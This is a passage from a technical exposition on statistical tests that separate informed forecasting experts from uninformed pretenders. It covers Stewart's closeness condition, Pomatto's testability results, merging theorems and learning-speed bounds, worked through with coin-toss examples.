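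Vovk's theorem uses a different measure, the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities and gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. A closeness condition based on this distance would pass this expert. It would still stop pretenders, because the average square roots in Stewart's proof multiply to zero whenever the Hellinger distances add up to infinity.

### How many laws an honest expert can fail under

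Everything so far depends on the overseer's prior, which she may worry is wrong. Stewart therefore also proves that, for every prior, the laws under which an honest expert has any chance of failing form a topologically small set.

"Small" has a technical meaning here. Two laws are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to everything that can happen up to some late date. A set of laws is nowhere dense if every region of the space, however tiny, contains a smaller region that the set misses. A set is topologically small, or "category I", if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. For example, the fractions are a small set on the number line, even though they come arbitrarily close to every number, because each fraction alone is nowhere dense and one can list them all.

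The proof uses laws that change late. An honest expert can fail only if there is some chance that the overseer's next-outcome forecasts converge to the truth. We can change any such law by leaving it alone for a million periods and then moving every probability well away from what the overseer will forecast. The new law is very close to the old one because they agree for so long, but under the new law her forecasts never converge to the truth. Stewart sorts the laws that the overseer can learn into a countable list of sets, according to when her forecasts might get close to the truth and how likely that is, and uses this kind of change to show that each set is nowhere dense.

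Some other tests lack this protection. An overseer who is sure that the data are tosses of a single coin could check whether the long-run share of ones matches the expert's first forecast. That works if she is right, but otherwise honest experts almost surely fail on a large set of laws. Olszewski and Sandroni have a test that rejects experts who too often forecast close to 50 percent, and it fails honest experts on a set of laws that is small only in a weaker sense. Stewart objects that a forecast near 50 percent can be very informative, for example to an overseer who expected 90 percent.

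However, a topologically small set can still be very probable. Stewart acknowledges that every prior gives probability 1 to some topologically small set. The overseer with two possible coins is an example. The laws under which her test fails honest experts form a topologically small set, as the theorem requires, but that set includes both of the laws she considers possible. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, describe an earlier test that Dekel and Feinberg built on topologically small sets. Olszewski and Sandroni used the difference between small and improbable sets to show that a pretender could pass it. Dekel and Feinberg's nonmanipulable test is a modified version that fixes this flaw.

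The result is also less reassuring given the laws that make the set small. These include processes that behave as expected for a million periods and then change for no reason. An overseer who thinks such changes unlikely should pay more attention to ε, which depends on her beliefs.

Stewart suggests that an overseer without a firm prior could choose one for the test under which she would not learn fast. She could, for instance, use the prior from the first example and always forecast 50 percent. This makes ε zero, but it also makes the test easy for people with ordinary knowledge. Anyone who forecasts a 2 percent chance of rain in a desert will soon be far ahead of a benchmark of 50 percent every day. The prior has to include what a pretender could easily know, but the more it includes, the faster the overseer may learn.

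### A version based on calibration

The overseer can also test calibration instead of using the score, as long as she guards against copying. In the example where she never catches up, a pretender who says 50 percent every period is as well calibrated as the honest expert, who says 80 or 20 percent.

One remedy comes from *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008), which checks whether each expert is calibrated given what the others forecast. Stewart proposes treating the overseer as one of the forecasters and failing any expert whose forecasts approach hers too quickly. The overseer would then look at the periods in which the expert said 80 percent and she said 50. About 80 percent of those outcomes are ones if the expert is honest, and about half are if the expert is guessing. Stewart expects this approach to give results similar to his own, although the exact closeness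 condition might differ.

Feinberg and Lambert constructed a path-only test based on calibration. As with Stewart's test, pretenders can't manipulate it, and honest experts fail it under at most a topologically small set of laws. Given Shmaya's theorem, an overseer who uses calibration instead of the score can change which laws honest experts fail under but can't eliminate their failures.

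## The opposing result: testing works when theories are restricted and learnable

The main alternative to Stewart's approach is to rule out certain theories before testing starts. People can learn about the remaining theories from data, so learning seems to help the overseer in this work.

### Naming the date by which you will know

One such class comes from *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1999), which describes a process in two stages. Nature first draws one of several component laws, and that law then generates the data. For example, Nature might pick one coin from a factory that makes coins with different biases, then toss it forever.

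The same process can be divided into components in many ways. At one extreme, the only component is the average of all the factory's coins. Someone who knows this component can still improve their predictions by watching the tosses, which reveal which coin is being tossed. At the other extreme, each component is one complete sequence of outcomes, fixed at the start. No record of past outcomes can then identify the component, because infinitely many sequences begin the same way. Jackson and colleagues look for components between these extremes that are both learnable and sufficient for prediction. Components are learnable if someone who watches the process for long enough can predict almost as well as someone who knows the component. They are sufficient for prediction if someone who knows the component gains little from past outcomes when predicting the distant future. Dividing the factory's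 coins by bias meets both requirements.

Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, designed a test for experts whose theories have components of this kind. According to a Technion (2007) announcement of a talk on the work, these theories include Markov processes and every process used in Bayesian statistics. The expert names a date by which she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies. Until then, she can watch the data without being judged. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that the test passes an expert who knows the process and that an uninformed expert can't manipulate it.

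A simplified example shows why a pretender fails. Suppose there are ten kinds of coin, with biases of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Every 1,000 tosses, someone swaps the coin for one of a random kind, until at some point the swaps stop and the last coin stays for good. The expert names a multiple of 1,000. When that toss arrives, she must predict the share of ones in the next 1,000 tosses to within 5 percentage points.

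If an honest expert knows that the last replacement comes after toss 50,000, she can name toss 51,000 as the point by which she will know the final coin's bias, even if she doesn't know it in advance. By then she has seen 1,000 tosses of that coin, which almost always reveal its bias, and her prediction is right more than 99 percent of the time.

The pretender doesn't know how long to wait. She may choose her date at random, but whatever odds she uses, there is some date she has a 99 percent chance of not waiting past. If the replacements continue past that date, she will almost certainly have to predict the results of coin tosses that haven't happened yet, with about a one in ten chance of being right.

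Choosing later dates doesn't help, because the replacements can always go on for longer. The pretender is in effect playing a game where she has to name a higher number than her opponent, and the minimax argument fails in that game. Sandroni and Shmaya describe the class used by Al-Najjar and colleagues as convex but not compact. It contains the mixtures of its laws but not all of their limits. In the coin example, the missing limit is a process in which the replacements never stop. An expert who knew that law could never predict the next 1,000 tosses well. A test that had to pass her would have to allow bad predictions, which would help pretenders too.

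The named date also prevents a pretender from continually making up for earlier errors, which is how she can pass the calibration test. Foster and Vohra describe calibration as a guarantee that forecasts will look right in hindsight, and merging as a guarantee about future outcomes. Al-Najjar and colleagues make the expert commit herself about the future. The drawback is that the overseer can't limit how much time an honest expert may ask for without turning away experts who would need longer to learn.

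### Opinions that never settle

Pomatto and colleagues restrict theories differently. They start from the statistician Leonard Savage's account of subjective probability, which derives a person's probabilities from her choices between bets. Savage's axioms require only finite additivity, meaning the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Standard probability theory extends this rule to infinite lists of events. The extended rule is called countable additivity, and every law in the sections above satisfies it.

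Whether probabilities are countably or only finitely additive affects what a person can learn. Suppose a birdwatcher thinks it equally likely that all swans are white and that someone will eventually see a black one, but gives zero probability to the first black sighting falling on any particular date. Countable additivity forbids this, because infinitely many zeros add up to zero, not 50 percent, but finite additivity allows it. As she sees more white swans, she rules out only dates to which she had given no probability, so she stays at 50 percent forever. With countable additivity, she would have to give some dates positive probability, and a long enough run of white swans would make her almost certain that all swans are white. In the lecture slides *Calibration and Approachability*, Pomatto calls this "a form of faith in induction".

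An opinion has the Blackwell–Dubins property if it merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it. The birdwatcher's opinion lacks this property. A friend who is certain that all swans are white holds a compatible opinion, yet however many white swans they see together, they remain 50 percentage points apart on whether a black one will ever appear. (Pomatto and colleagues also require that an opinion let one split any event into parts of any proportion, which this simple example doesn't. Their own example does, and it has the same permanent gap.)

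The reason is that the birdwatcher's opinion is an average of her friend's opinion and that of someone certain that a black swan will appear, but later than any date you could name. These two opinions give the same probability to every finite record, so no data can distinguish them. Pomatto and colleagues prove that an opinion lacks the Blackwell–Dubins property exactly when it is an average of two different opinions that agree on every finite record. All countably additive opinions have the property, and so do some others. The property guarantees that an overseer will learn the truth only if her opinion was compatible with the truth to begin with.

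If opinions must have this property, an overseer can use a test that no pretender can manipulate and that passes honest experts with a probability as high as she likes. In the test used for the proof, the overseer first picks a sequence, say all ones, and the expert then hands over her whole opinion before the record begins. The overseer finds the shortest opening run of ones that has a probability below 1 percent under that opinion, and fails the expert if the record opens with that run. The run is seven ones long if the expert announces a fair coin, and 44 if she announces a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9. An honest expert therefore fails less than 1 percent of the time. A pretender who picks at random from a list of opinions is certain to fail if the record opens with the longest run that any of them requires.

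"Nonmanipulable" here means only that some initial sequence of outcomes would make the pretender fail. A pretender who announces that a coin is fair fails only if the first seven outcomes are all ones. If the coin lands 1 with probability 0.3, she is badly wrong but still passes more than 99.9 percent of the time. The test deters a pretender who judges it by her worst case, but it would catch few of those who took it.

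Pomatto and colleagues also show that a stronger guarantee, that pretenders fail on all but a topologically small set of sequences, is impossible in this setting if the test must pass honest experts. Dekel and Feinberg, and later Olszewski and Sandroni, found tests with that guarantee for ordinary laws. But under any definition of "small" that follows a few natural rules, some opinion with the Blackwell–Dubins property gives every small set probability zero. If the test passed that opinion only on a small set, an expert who honestly held it would be sure to fail. The test therefore has to pass the opinion on a larger set, where a pretender who announces the same opinion also passes.

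If the expert may announce any opinion, every test that passes honest experts is manipulable. Tests that use a whole theory depend on finding a date after which, according to the theory, a certain kind of surprise is unlikely. No such date exists if an expert is certain that the black swan will come, but after any given date. A test that must also pass this expert can no longer screen out pretenders.

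In the formal proof, Pomatto and colleagues repair the minimax argument by letting Nature choose any finitely additive probability, which makes its set of choices compact, as the argument requires. The expert can't announce some of these choices, because they put positive weight on single sequences. But for each of those, she can announce an opinion that gives at least as much probability to every event that a finite record could confirm. Rejection is one of these events, and the announced opinion makes it unlikely, so Nature's choice does too.

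### Which paradigms an overseer can test

Pomatto later returned to ordinary laws and asked which paradigms an overseer can test. He calls a paradigm testable if, however small an error rate the overseer demands, there is a test that

- passes honest experts whose law is in the paradigm,
- makes every pretender's strategy fail under at least one law in it, and
- gives its verdict after a number of observations that the overseer can calculate from the announced law.

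An expert who announces a law outside the paradigm fails automatically.

His answer depends on the distance between laws, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Singular laws are at distance 1, the maximum. A paradigm is testable exactly when a prior over its laws can be chosen so that the averaged law's distance from every law in the paradigm is as close to 1 as desired. In other words, an overseer with that prior makes forecasts that no expert in the paradigm would make.

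The paradigm of all coins with a fixed bias is testable when the overseer finds every bias equally plausible. Her averaged law gives every exact long-run share of ones probability zero, so it is singular with respect to every coin's law, and the rule "pass if the score is above 1" works. Under her averaged law, every number of ones from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely in 1,000 tosses. An expert who announces a fair coin scores above 1 if the number of ones is between 460 and 540. This happens 99 percent of the time if the expert is honest, but only 8 percent of the time under the overseer's beliefs. Announcing a different bias would not give a pretender a better chance, and after 10,000 tosses the pretender's chance falls to 3 percent.

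The pretender can no longer take the overseer's own law and exclude one history, because the result isn't the law of any coin. She has to pick a bias, and every bias is likely to fail under the averaged law, so picking one at random doesn't help. Since the averaged law is an average over coins, she must also be likely to fail under some individual coins. The test achieves more than Pomatto's definition requires, because the pretender fails under most coins, weighted by the overseer's prior, which is Stewart's stricter requirement.

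The converse uses the minimax argument to find one averaged law that is bad for every strategy. If that law were in the paradigm, a pretender could announce it and pass as often as an honest expert. A testable paradigm must therefore leave out some averages of its own laws, and these must be far from every law it contains. Pomatto mentions the paradigm of all laws that make the first outcome a one with probability below 25 percent or above 75 percent. It leaves out many averages of its laws, but the gap is too small for an overseer to test it.

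Markov processes are testable. In a Markov process, the chance of each outcome depends only on the previous outcome. For example, the chance of rain tomorrow might be 70 percent after a rainy day and 20 percent after a dry one. In the long run, the share of rainy days followed by another rainy day equals that 70 percent exactly. An overseer whose prior is spread smoothly over the possible values gives each exact value probability zero, so the law she gets by averaging over that prior is singular with respect to every Markov law.

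Pomatto has a similar result for mixing processes, in which early outcomes have almost no effect on the probabilities of events far enough in the future. A paradigm of mixing laws is testable if, for every n, it contains n laws that completely disagree about the distant future. The overseer averages these n laws with equal weights, and the average is at a distance of at least 1 − 1/n from every law in the paradigm.

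Without that variety, a narrower paradigm can be harder to test. An overseer who has narrowed a coin's bias to two values knows more than one who considers every bias possible, but she can no longer test an expert, because a pretender can guess between the two.

Paradigms built around a good baseline model have the same problem. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent study decision makers who have a baseline model, suspect that it is slightly wrong, and consider all laws within some fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. The divergence of a law from the baseline is the average logarithm of the score that an honest expert would end up with against the baseline over an unlimited record. Pomatto proves that such a paradigm is not testable. Any average of these laws also lies within the fixed divergence, so the average can't be almost singular with respect to the baseline. If the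 limit is 1 nat, the distance between them is at most 0.80. His proof then implies that no test with a finite verdict can keep both kinds of error below 10 percent, however much data the overseer collects.

Pomatto also shows how large a testable paradigm can be. An overseer can choose any single law as a benchmark and admit every law whose distance from it is close to 1. She can test this paradigm at a matching error rate, and no larger testable paradigm contains it.

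Even where no test works well, some likelihood-ratio test is the least manipulable. Pomatto proves this for an overseer who fixes the number of observations for each law and how often honest experts must pass. The test compares the expert's score with a threshold, which may differ from law to law. No other test that meets the same requirements leaves a pretender with a lower guaranteed chance of passing. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all rules that accept a true hypothesis at a given rate, a likelihood-ratio rule is the least likely to accept it when a particular alternative is true. Here the expert's law is the hypothesis and the overseer's averaged law is the alternative. The overseer picks the prior that makes a pretender's best chance of passing as small as possible.

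Pomatto shows that if one deadline works for the whole paradigm, as 1,000 tosses do for coins, the overseer can use a path-only test and doesn't need the expert's whole law.

### An expert who knows only the mix of coins

An expert might know the factory's mix of coins without knowing which coin Nature picked. Her law is then exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a record depends on how many ones it contains but not on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable law describes a coin whose bias Nature draws from some mix.

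Once the paradigm includes these laws, it also includes the overseer's averaged law. A pretender can announce that all biases are equally likely and make the same forecasts as the overseer. Sandroni and Shmaya show that any path-only test with a fixed deadline that passes honest experts can then be manipulated. Shmaya had earlier proved that unlimited data doesn't prevent manipulation either when the laws are unrestricted. But Sandroni and Shmaya construct a path-only test that works when the laws are restricted and the overseer has unlimited data.

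The test works because an expert's forecasts along a single history reveal her entire mix. If her first forecast is 1/2, the average bias in her mix is 1/2. If the first toss is a one and she then forecasts 2/3, the average squared bias is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Each later forecast gives the average of a higher power of the bias, and together these averages determine the mix. The long-run share of ones reveals the bias that Nature drew. The overseer can then apply a version of Olszewski and Sandroni's whole-theory test to the claimed mix and the drawn bias. Honest experts pass with probability 1. Each pretender's strategy is certain to fail under all but a topologically small set of exchangeable laws.

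The test requires an infinite record, although a finite one lets the overseer estimate the bias as precisely as she likes. Certification is therefore possible in principle, but she never reaches a verdict she could act on.

### The conflict with Stewart's result

These results appear to contradict Stewart's. His test fails honest experts when the overseer learns the truth quickly, because a pretender learns along with her. Al-Najjar and colleagues, and Pomatto and colleagues, find that testing works when theories let people learn from data and breaks down when experts may propose any theory.

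Sandroni and Shmaya give a test that can tell experts from pretenders when the process is exchangeable, even though an overseer who starts with every bias equally plausible learns to forecast any such process about as well as an expert does. They compare this with the unrestricted case, where nobody can learn to forecast every possible process and Shmaya's theorem rules out such a test.

Even simple coin tosses seem to support both sides. If the coin has only two possible biases, the overseer learns quickly and testing fails. She also learns the bias when it can be anything between 0 and 1, but in that case Pomatto's rule separates honest experts from pretenders quite well after 1,000 tosses.

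## How fast the overseer learns, and where the line falls

The two coins differ in how fast the overseer learns their bias. When there are only two possible biases, she learns so quickly that an honest expert can hardly get ahead of her. She takes longer when any bias is possible, and the honest expert's lead keeps growing as the record gets longer.

### The most an honest expert can gain

Let w be the prior probability that the overseer gives to the true law. The argument from the two-coin example works for any w. The overseer gives any record at least w times the probability that an honest expert gives it, so an honest score cannot exceed 1/w. This ceiling is 2 (0.69 nats) with two equally likely laws and 100 (4.6 nats) with a hundred.

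The ceiling also limits how long the overseer can stay wrong. Suppose the true probability of a one is p and the overseer says q. In that period the honest expert gains, on average,

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

nats. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, and it is always at least 2(p − q)². For p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 it is 0.193, slightly more than 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. The average gains over the whole record add up to at most ln(1/w), so the squared gaps add up to at most ½ ln(1/w) on average. Ray Solomonoff found a bound of this kind in 1978, and Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, extends it to any finite number of possible outcomes.

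For the coin whose bias is either 0.8 or 0.2, the bound on the average sum of squared gaps is 0.347. The actual average is 0.318, so the bound is fairly tight. The bound also implies that the overseer will be off by more than 0.1 in fewer than 35 periods on average, even if the record never ends.

A sum with a finite average is finite with probability 1. The honest expert therefore fails the closeness condition under every law that the overseer gave positive prior probability, however small.

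The limit applies to the average, so the squared gaps can add up to much more on an unlucky record. Suppose the overseer gives equal weight to a fair coin and to a machine that produces only ones, and she is in fact watching the coin. If the record opens with ten ones, she becomes almost certain that she is watching the machine. When a zero then rules out the machine, the squared gaps have already added up to 2.2, over six times the limit on the average. The chance that a fair coin opens with ten ones is only 1 in 1,024. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2018) discusses bounds on the total itself, one of which implies that, with probability at least 95 percent, the squared gaps never add up to more than about ln(1/w) + 6.

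These bounds limit the finite version of Stewart's test, in which the overseer waits until the squared gaps add up to 6. The average total can reach 6 only if the overseer gave the true law a prior probability below about 1 in 163,000. With a hundred equally likely coins, the average total is at most 2.3. An honest expert's total therefore reaches 6 at most 38 percent of the time, and otherwise the overseer waits forever.

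### A coin that could have any bias

If the overseer considers every bias equally plausible, each exact bias has prior probability zero, so the ceiling of 1/w no longer applies. She still learns, and after t tosses of a coin with bias 0.3, her forecast is typically off by about √(0.21/t), which is 4.6 percentage points after 100 tosses and 1.4 after 1,000.

The squared gaps shrink like 0.21/t, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the average total of the squared gaps goes to infinity. Stewart uses the central limit theorem to rule out the possibility that a few unlucky records account for this average. The theorem implies that the gap is seldom much smaller than its typical size, so on a large enough share of dates the squared gap is at least some small constant divided by t. For any bias strictly between 0 and 1, the sum therefore goes to infinity with probability 1, and the honest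 expert passes Stewart's test.

A two-headed coin shows why he excludes probabilities of 0 and 1. An honest expert says 100 percent on every toss. After t heads in a row the overseer says (t + 1)/(t + 2), so the gap between them is 1/(t + 2), and the squared gaps add up to only 0.645. The expert fails the closeness condition, even though her score after n tosses is n + 1.

For other biases, the honest score is n + 1 times the probability that the honest expert gives to the observed number of ones. This is because the overseer considers every number of ones from 0 to n equally likely, so she gives each a probability of 1/(n + 1). With a bias of 0.3, the score is highest when 30 percent of the tosses are ones.

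| Tosses | Highest honest score | Median honest score | Honest score below 1 | Pretender who always says 0.3 scores above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 7 | 3.7% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 27.5 | 22 | 1.0% | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 87 | 69 | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The last column is an average over all the biases the overseer considers possible. The pretender gets ahead only when the number of ones is close to what a bias of 0.3 would produce. After 1,000 tosses, 75 of the 1,001 possible counts are close enough. If the coin is fair, her score after 100 tosses is typically about 1/760.

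The overseer's learning doesn't help the pretender here. If she copies the overseer, her score stays at exactly 1, and if she names a bias at the start, she is probably wrong. The honest expert's lead comes from the early tosses, when she already knew the bias and the overseer didn't. That lead never disappears, and toss t adds about 1/(2t) nats to it on average.

The rule "score above 1" works this well only if the expert must name one bias and keep to it, because otherwise a pretender can exclude one history at random. Waiting until the squared gaps total 6 would protect the overseer against this strategy, but for a bias of 0.3 the average total doesn't reach 6 until about nine trillion tosses. The overseer would do better to require a score of 20, which a pretender reaches with probability at most 5 percent, whatever the pretender's strategy. An honest expert scores above 20 about 57 percent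 of the time after 1,000 tosses and 91 percent of the time after 10,000.

### More unknowns, more evidence

Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, found that for a law with d unknown parameters, the honest expert's average lead after n observations is (d/2) ln n nats plus a constant. The coin has one unknown parameter, so the lead is ½ ln n plus a constant. A record ten times as long therefore multiplies the score by about √10, or 3.2, which matches the medians in the table.

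*Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) gives an intuitive reason for the rate. With n observations, one can usually estimate a parameter to within about 1/√n. Laws whose parameters all lie within that distance of the true ones fit the data almost as well as the true law. Together they have a prior probability of roughly n^(−d/2), which replaces w in the ceiling of 1/w. As the overseer gets more data, she can confuse fewer laws with the true one, so the honest score can go higher.

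After 1,000 tosses of the coin, the highest honest score is 27.5, the same as if the overseer had given the truth a prior probability of 1/27.5, or 3.6 percent. A range of biases 3.6 percentage points wide has that prior probability, and 1,000 tosses can locate the bias about that precisely.

Lattimore and Hutter also extend the upper bound on the lead to data that depend on their own past, provided that the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters and the prior density is continuous at the truth. For the coin with every bias θ equally plausible, their bound comes to

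½ ln(n / (2πθ(1 − θ))).

With θ = 0.3 and n = 1,000, this is 3.3 nats, which corresponds to the highest score of 27.5. The true average is about half a nat lower, because the number of ones is rarely exactly 300.

One example is a Markov process with N states, which has N(N − 1) parameters. If rain depends only on yesterday's weather, there are two parameters, the chance of rain after a wet day and the chance after a dry one. An honest expert's lead then grows like ln n, and her score grows in proportion to n instead of √n. An overseer with more parameters to learn can test an expert more sharply. With ten kinds of weather there would be 90 parameters, and once the record was long enough for the formula to apply, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 10⁴⁵.

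The expert's average lead per observation still goes to zero, at the rate (ln n)/n. After 1,000 tosses of the coin, it is about 0.003 nats per toss. So the overseer ends up forecasting almost as well as the expert, even though the evidence that the expert knew more keeps accumulating.

### How fast is too fast

The coin lies almost exactly on the boundary between the two kinds of learning. In *The speed of rational learning*, Sandroni and Smorodinsky (1999) showed that if the true law is absolutely continuous with respect to the overseer's averaged law, her next-outcome forecasts converge at a rate of 1/√t on all but a vanishing share of dates. As Stewart describes this standard, the gap between her forecast and the true probability, multiplied by √t, must go to zero on those dates. For a coin with bias 0.3, that product stays around 0.46, so the coin just misses the standard.

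The exception for some dates is necessary. Suppose the overseer is exactly right except in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where her gaps are 0.4, 0.4/2, 0.4/3, 0.4/4 and so on. The squared gaps add up to 0.26, so she learns fast by Stewart's measure. But in the exceptional period near one million, her gap is still 0.02, about twenty times 1/√t.

Sandroni and Smorodinsky also asked the reverse question, whether fast convergence guarantees absolute continuity. They found a much stricter general threshold of 1/t, although 1/√t is enough under some conditions. They show that these rates are sharp.

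A theorem that Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev proved in 1977 helps explain why there are two thresholds. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, state it for sequences of zeros and ones. Suppose the true law and the overseer's averaged law both give every finite history positive probability. Then the true law is absolutely continuous with respect to hers exactly when the squared Hellinger distances between the true forecasts and hers have a finite sum, with probability 1 under the true law. For forecasts p and q, the squared Hellinger distance is

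2(1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

This is twice the amount by which the average square root in Stewart's proof falls short of 1.

The squared Hellinger distance is at least the squared gap and at most twice the gap. If both forecasts stay between 5 and 95 percent, it is also at most ten times the squared gap, so the sum of the squared distances is finite exactly when the sum of the squared gaps is. An honest expert is then certain to fail Stewart's closeness condition exactly when the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, and gaps that shrink slightly faster than 1/√t can be enough for both.

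When the forecasts are near 0 or 1, the squared Hellinger distance can be almost as large as the gap itself. For the two-headed coin, both are roughly 1/t, so the squared Hellinger distances add up to infinity even though the squared gaps don't. To guarantee absolute continuity whatever the forecasts, the gaps themselves must have a finite sum, so they must shrink a little faster than 1/t.

Under some laws, an honest expert may either pass or fail, depending on the tosses. Suppose the overseer always forecasts 50 percent, and the first toss is fair. If it lands 1, all later tosses are also fair, so the honest expert makes the same forecasts as the overseer and fails. If it lands 0, each later toss lands 1 with probability 0.8, so her forecasts differ from the overseer's by 0.3 in every period after the first, and she passes. This law is neither absolutely continuous with respect to the overseer's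 nor singular to it.

All these theorems hold "with probability 1", so they allow exceptions without identifying them. Huttegger and colleagues identify the exceptions for laws that a computer can calculate and that give every finite history positive probability. They use Martin-Löf randomness, a standard definition of randomness for a single infinite sequence. Roughly, a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a law if no test that a computer could run would show that it is untypical of that law.

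Suppose the honest expert's average lead stays below some fixed limit, as it does whenever w is positive. Huttegger and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true forecasts and the overseer's then have a finite sum along every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for the true law. They also prove that, for every other sequence, the sum is infinite for at least one such overseer. So if an overseer gave the truth positive weight and still fails to catch up quickly, the record is untypical of the truth.

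### Learning the next outcome without learning everything

Pomatto connects Stewart's result with his own in an appendix. If the squared gaps add up to infinity with probability 1 under the true law, the honest score also goes to infinity with probability 1. Under the overseer's averaged law, the same score settles at a finite limit with probability 1, because its expected value never changes. The score therefore goes to infinity with probability 1 under the true law and probability 0 under the averaged law, so the two laws are singular. When ε is zero in Stewart's test, the laws for which this holds form a paradigm that meets Pomatto's condition for testability.

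Singularity rules out full merging, but it leaves room for weak merging, as with the overseer who thinks every bias possible.

| What the overseer doesn't know | Her typical gap | Honest expert's lead after n periods | Does Stewart's test pass honest experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new hidden toss every period | 0.3, always | 0.19n nats | Yes |
| One coin's bias, anywhere from 0 to 1 | proportional to 1/√t | about ½ ln n nats | Yes |
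| Which of 100 coins it is | shrinks exponentially | at most 4.6 nats | No |

The two schools therefore meant different things by "learning". Stewart's test has trouble when the overseer learns so fast that the honest expert's total lead stays finite. An overseer learns more slowly than that about a coin with any bias or a Markov process, and a test can still separate experts from pretenders.

Coins and Markov processes are more useful examples of singularity than the randomly picked priors in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, because in them the overseer eventually forecasts well and can also test the expert.

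The number of possible laws doesn't determine which case applies. Suppose the overseer knows that every toss after the first is fair, but the first toss's bias could be anything from 0 to 1. There are infinitely many possible laws, each with prior probability zero. But an honest expert can differ from her only on the first toss, and her score can never exceed 2. The lead can keep growing only if the difference between the laws keeps affecting the data.

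Whether an honest expert passes also depends on what she knows. Suppose the overseer thinks every bias equally plausible, and the expert knows only that the factory spreads its coins' biases evenly between 0.25 and 0.35. The expert's prior is ten times as dense as the overseer's on that range and zero elsewhere, so her score can never exceed 10. She is honest and well informed, but she fails Stewart's test because the overseer soon learns nearly everything that the expert's knowledge of the factory could add. The score of an expert who knows the particular coin's bias has no such limit.

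### Tests that work only in the worst case

Speed of learning doesn't explain every positive result. The test by Al-Najjar and colleagues can work even when the overseer learns fast, because the test meets a weaker standard than Stewart's does.

In the earlier example, someone keeps replacing a coin until an unknown date, and the expert has to name a date by which she will know the final coin's bias. The last replacement has only countably many possible dates, so an overseer with a prior can give each of them positive probability. Every honest expert then has a ceiling of 1/w and fails Stewart's test.

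The date-naming test passes these experts. But a pretender who knows the overseer's prior can calculate a date by which there is a 99 percent chance that the replacements have stopped. If she names a slightly later date and watches the tosses until then, she will probably pass. The test still fails her under some law, which is all that nonmanipulability requires, but the overseer considers that law very unlikely.

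The same reasoning explains how Sandroni and Shmaya can test experts on exchangeable processes. Suppose a pretender announces that every bias is equally likely. If the data follow the overseer's averaged law, the announcement is correct and the test has to pass it. The pretender therefore passes for almost every bias the coin might have, even though she fails under all but a topologically small set of exchangeable laws.

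Pomatto and colleagues allow only opinions with the Blackwell–Dubins property, but this restriction doesn't make the overseer a fast learner either. Many of the allowed opinions are singular to one another, and no single prior is compatible with all of them.

### Where the line falls in a finite record

The distinction between finite and infinite leads is sharp only for an endless record. Suppose one overseer thinks any bias possible, while another considers only the hundred biases 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, each equally likely. If the true bias is 0.3, the honest expert passes Stewart's test with the first overseer and fails it with the second.

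For a long time, the scores with the two overseers are hard to tell apart. After 1,000 tosses the highest honest score is 27.5 with either overseer, because that is too few tosses to distinguish a bias of 0.3 from 0.29 or 0.31. After 10,000 tosses it is 87 with the first overseer and 84 with the second. The ceiling of 100 makes much difference only later, and by a million tosses the scores are 871 with the first and 100 with the second.

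Pomatto's condition reflects this better because it depends on the distance between laws, not on whether a sum is finite. The laws of the hundred coins are mutually singular, so the second overseer's averaged law is at a distance of 0.99 from each of them. With a long enough record, the rule "score above 1" can therefore keep both kinds of error to about 1 percent. With only two coins, the distance is 0.5, and no amount of data brings both errors close to zero.

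## What is lost when an honest expert fails

Whether failing an honest expert does any harm depends on what the overseer wanted from the expert. Stewart says that an overseer who learns fast enough to fail an honest expert "may have no need for the expert", which would make the failure harmless.

### An overseer with time to learn

In the earlier example, one coin toss at the start permanently sets the chance of a one at 0.8 or 0.2. Suppose the overseer gets a point for each correct guess. An honest expert knows from the beginning which outcome is more likely. The overseer guesses at random the first time, and after that her best guess is whichever outcome has been more common so far. Early on, this sometimes leads her to guess the less likely outcome, but over the endless record she makes, on average, only 0.83 fewer correct guesses in total than the expert.

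Economists usually weigh such payoffs with a discount factor, which gives the value of a point next period relative to a point now. With a factor of 0.99, the weights of all periods add up to 100, so the overseer's weighted average loss is at most 0.0083 points per period. A more patient overseer has a factor closer to 1, which makes this loss smaller.

Stewart says that the loss vanishes in this way whenever the squared gaps between the overseer's forecasts and the true probabilities have a finite sum. He doesn't spell out the proof, but it is short. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, acting on a forecast lowers her payoff on average by at most twice the gap between that forecast and the truth. Because the squared gaps have a finite sum, the gaps shrink to zero, so from some date on she loses almost nothing each period. A patient enough overseer gives very little weight to the periods before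 that date. Patience doesn't help if her forecasts never approach the true probabilities. For example, if a new hidden toss sets the chances each period, she loses 0.3 points per period forever.

This argument only requires the gaps to shrink to zero, however slowly. It therefore also applies to many honest experts who pass Stewart's test, such as one who knows a coin's bias when the overseer finds every bias equally plausible. If the true bias is 0.3 and the overseer loses the squared difference between her forecast and each outcome, her expected loss on each toss exceeds the expert's by exactly the squared gap. Over a million tosses, this excess adds up to about 2.6 points, or less than three millionths of a point per toss. A patient overseer therefore gains hardly more from this expert's forecasts than from those of an expert who fails.

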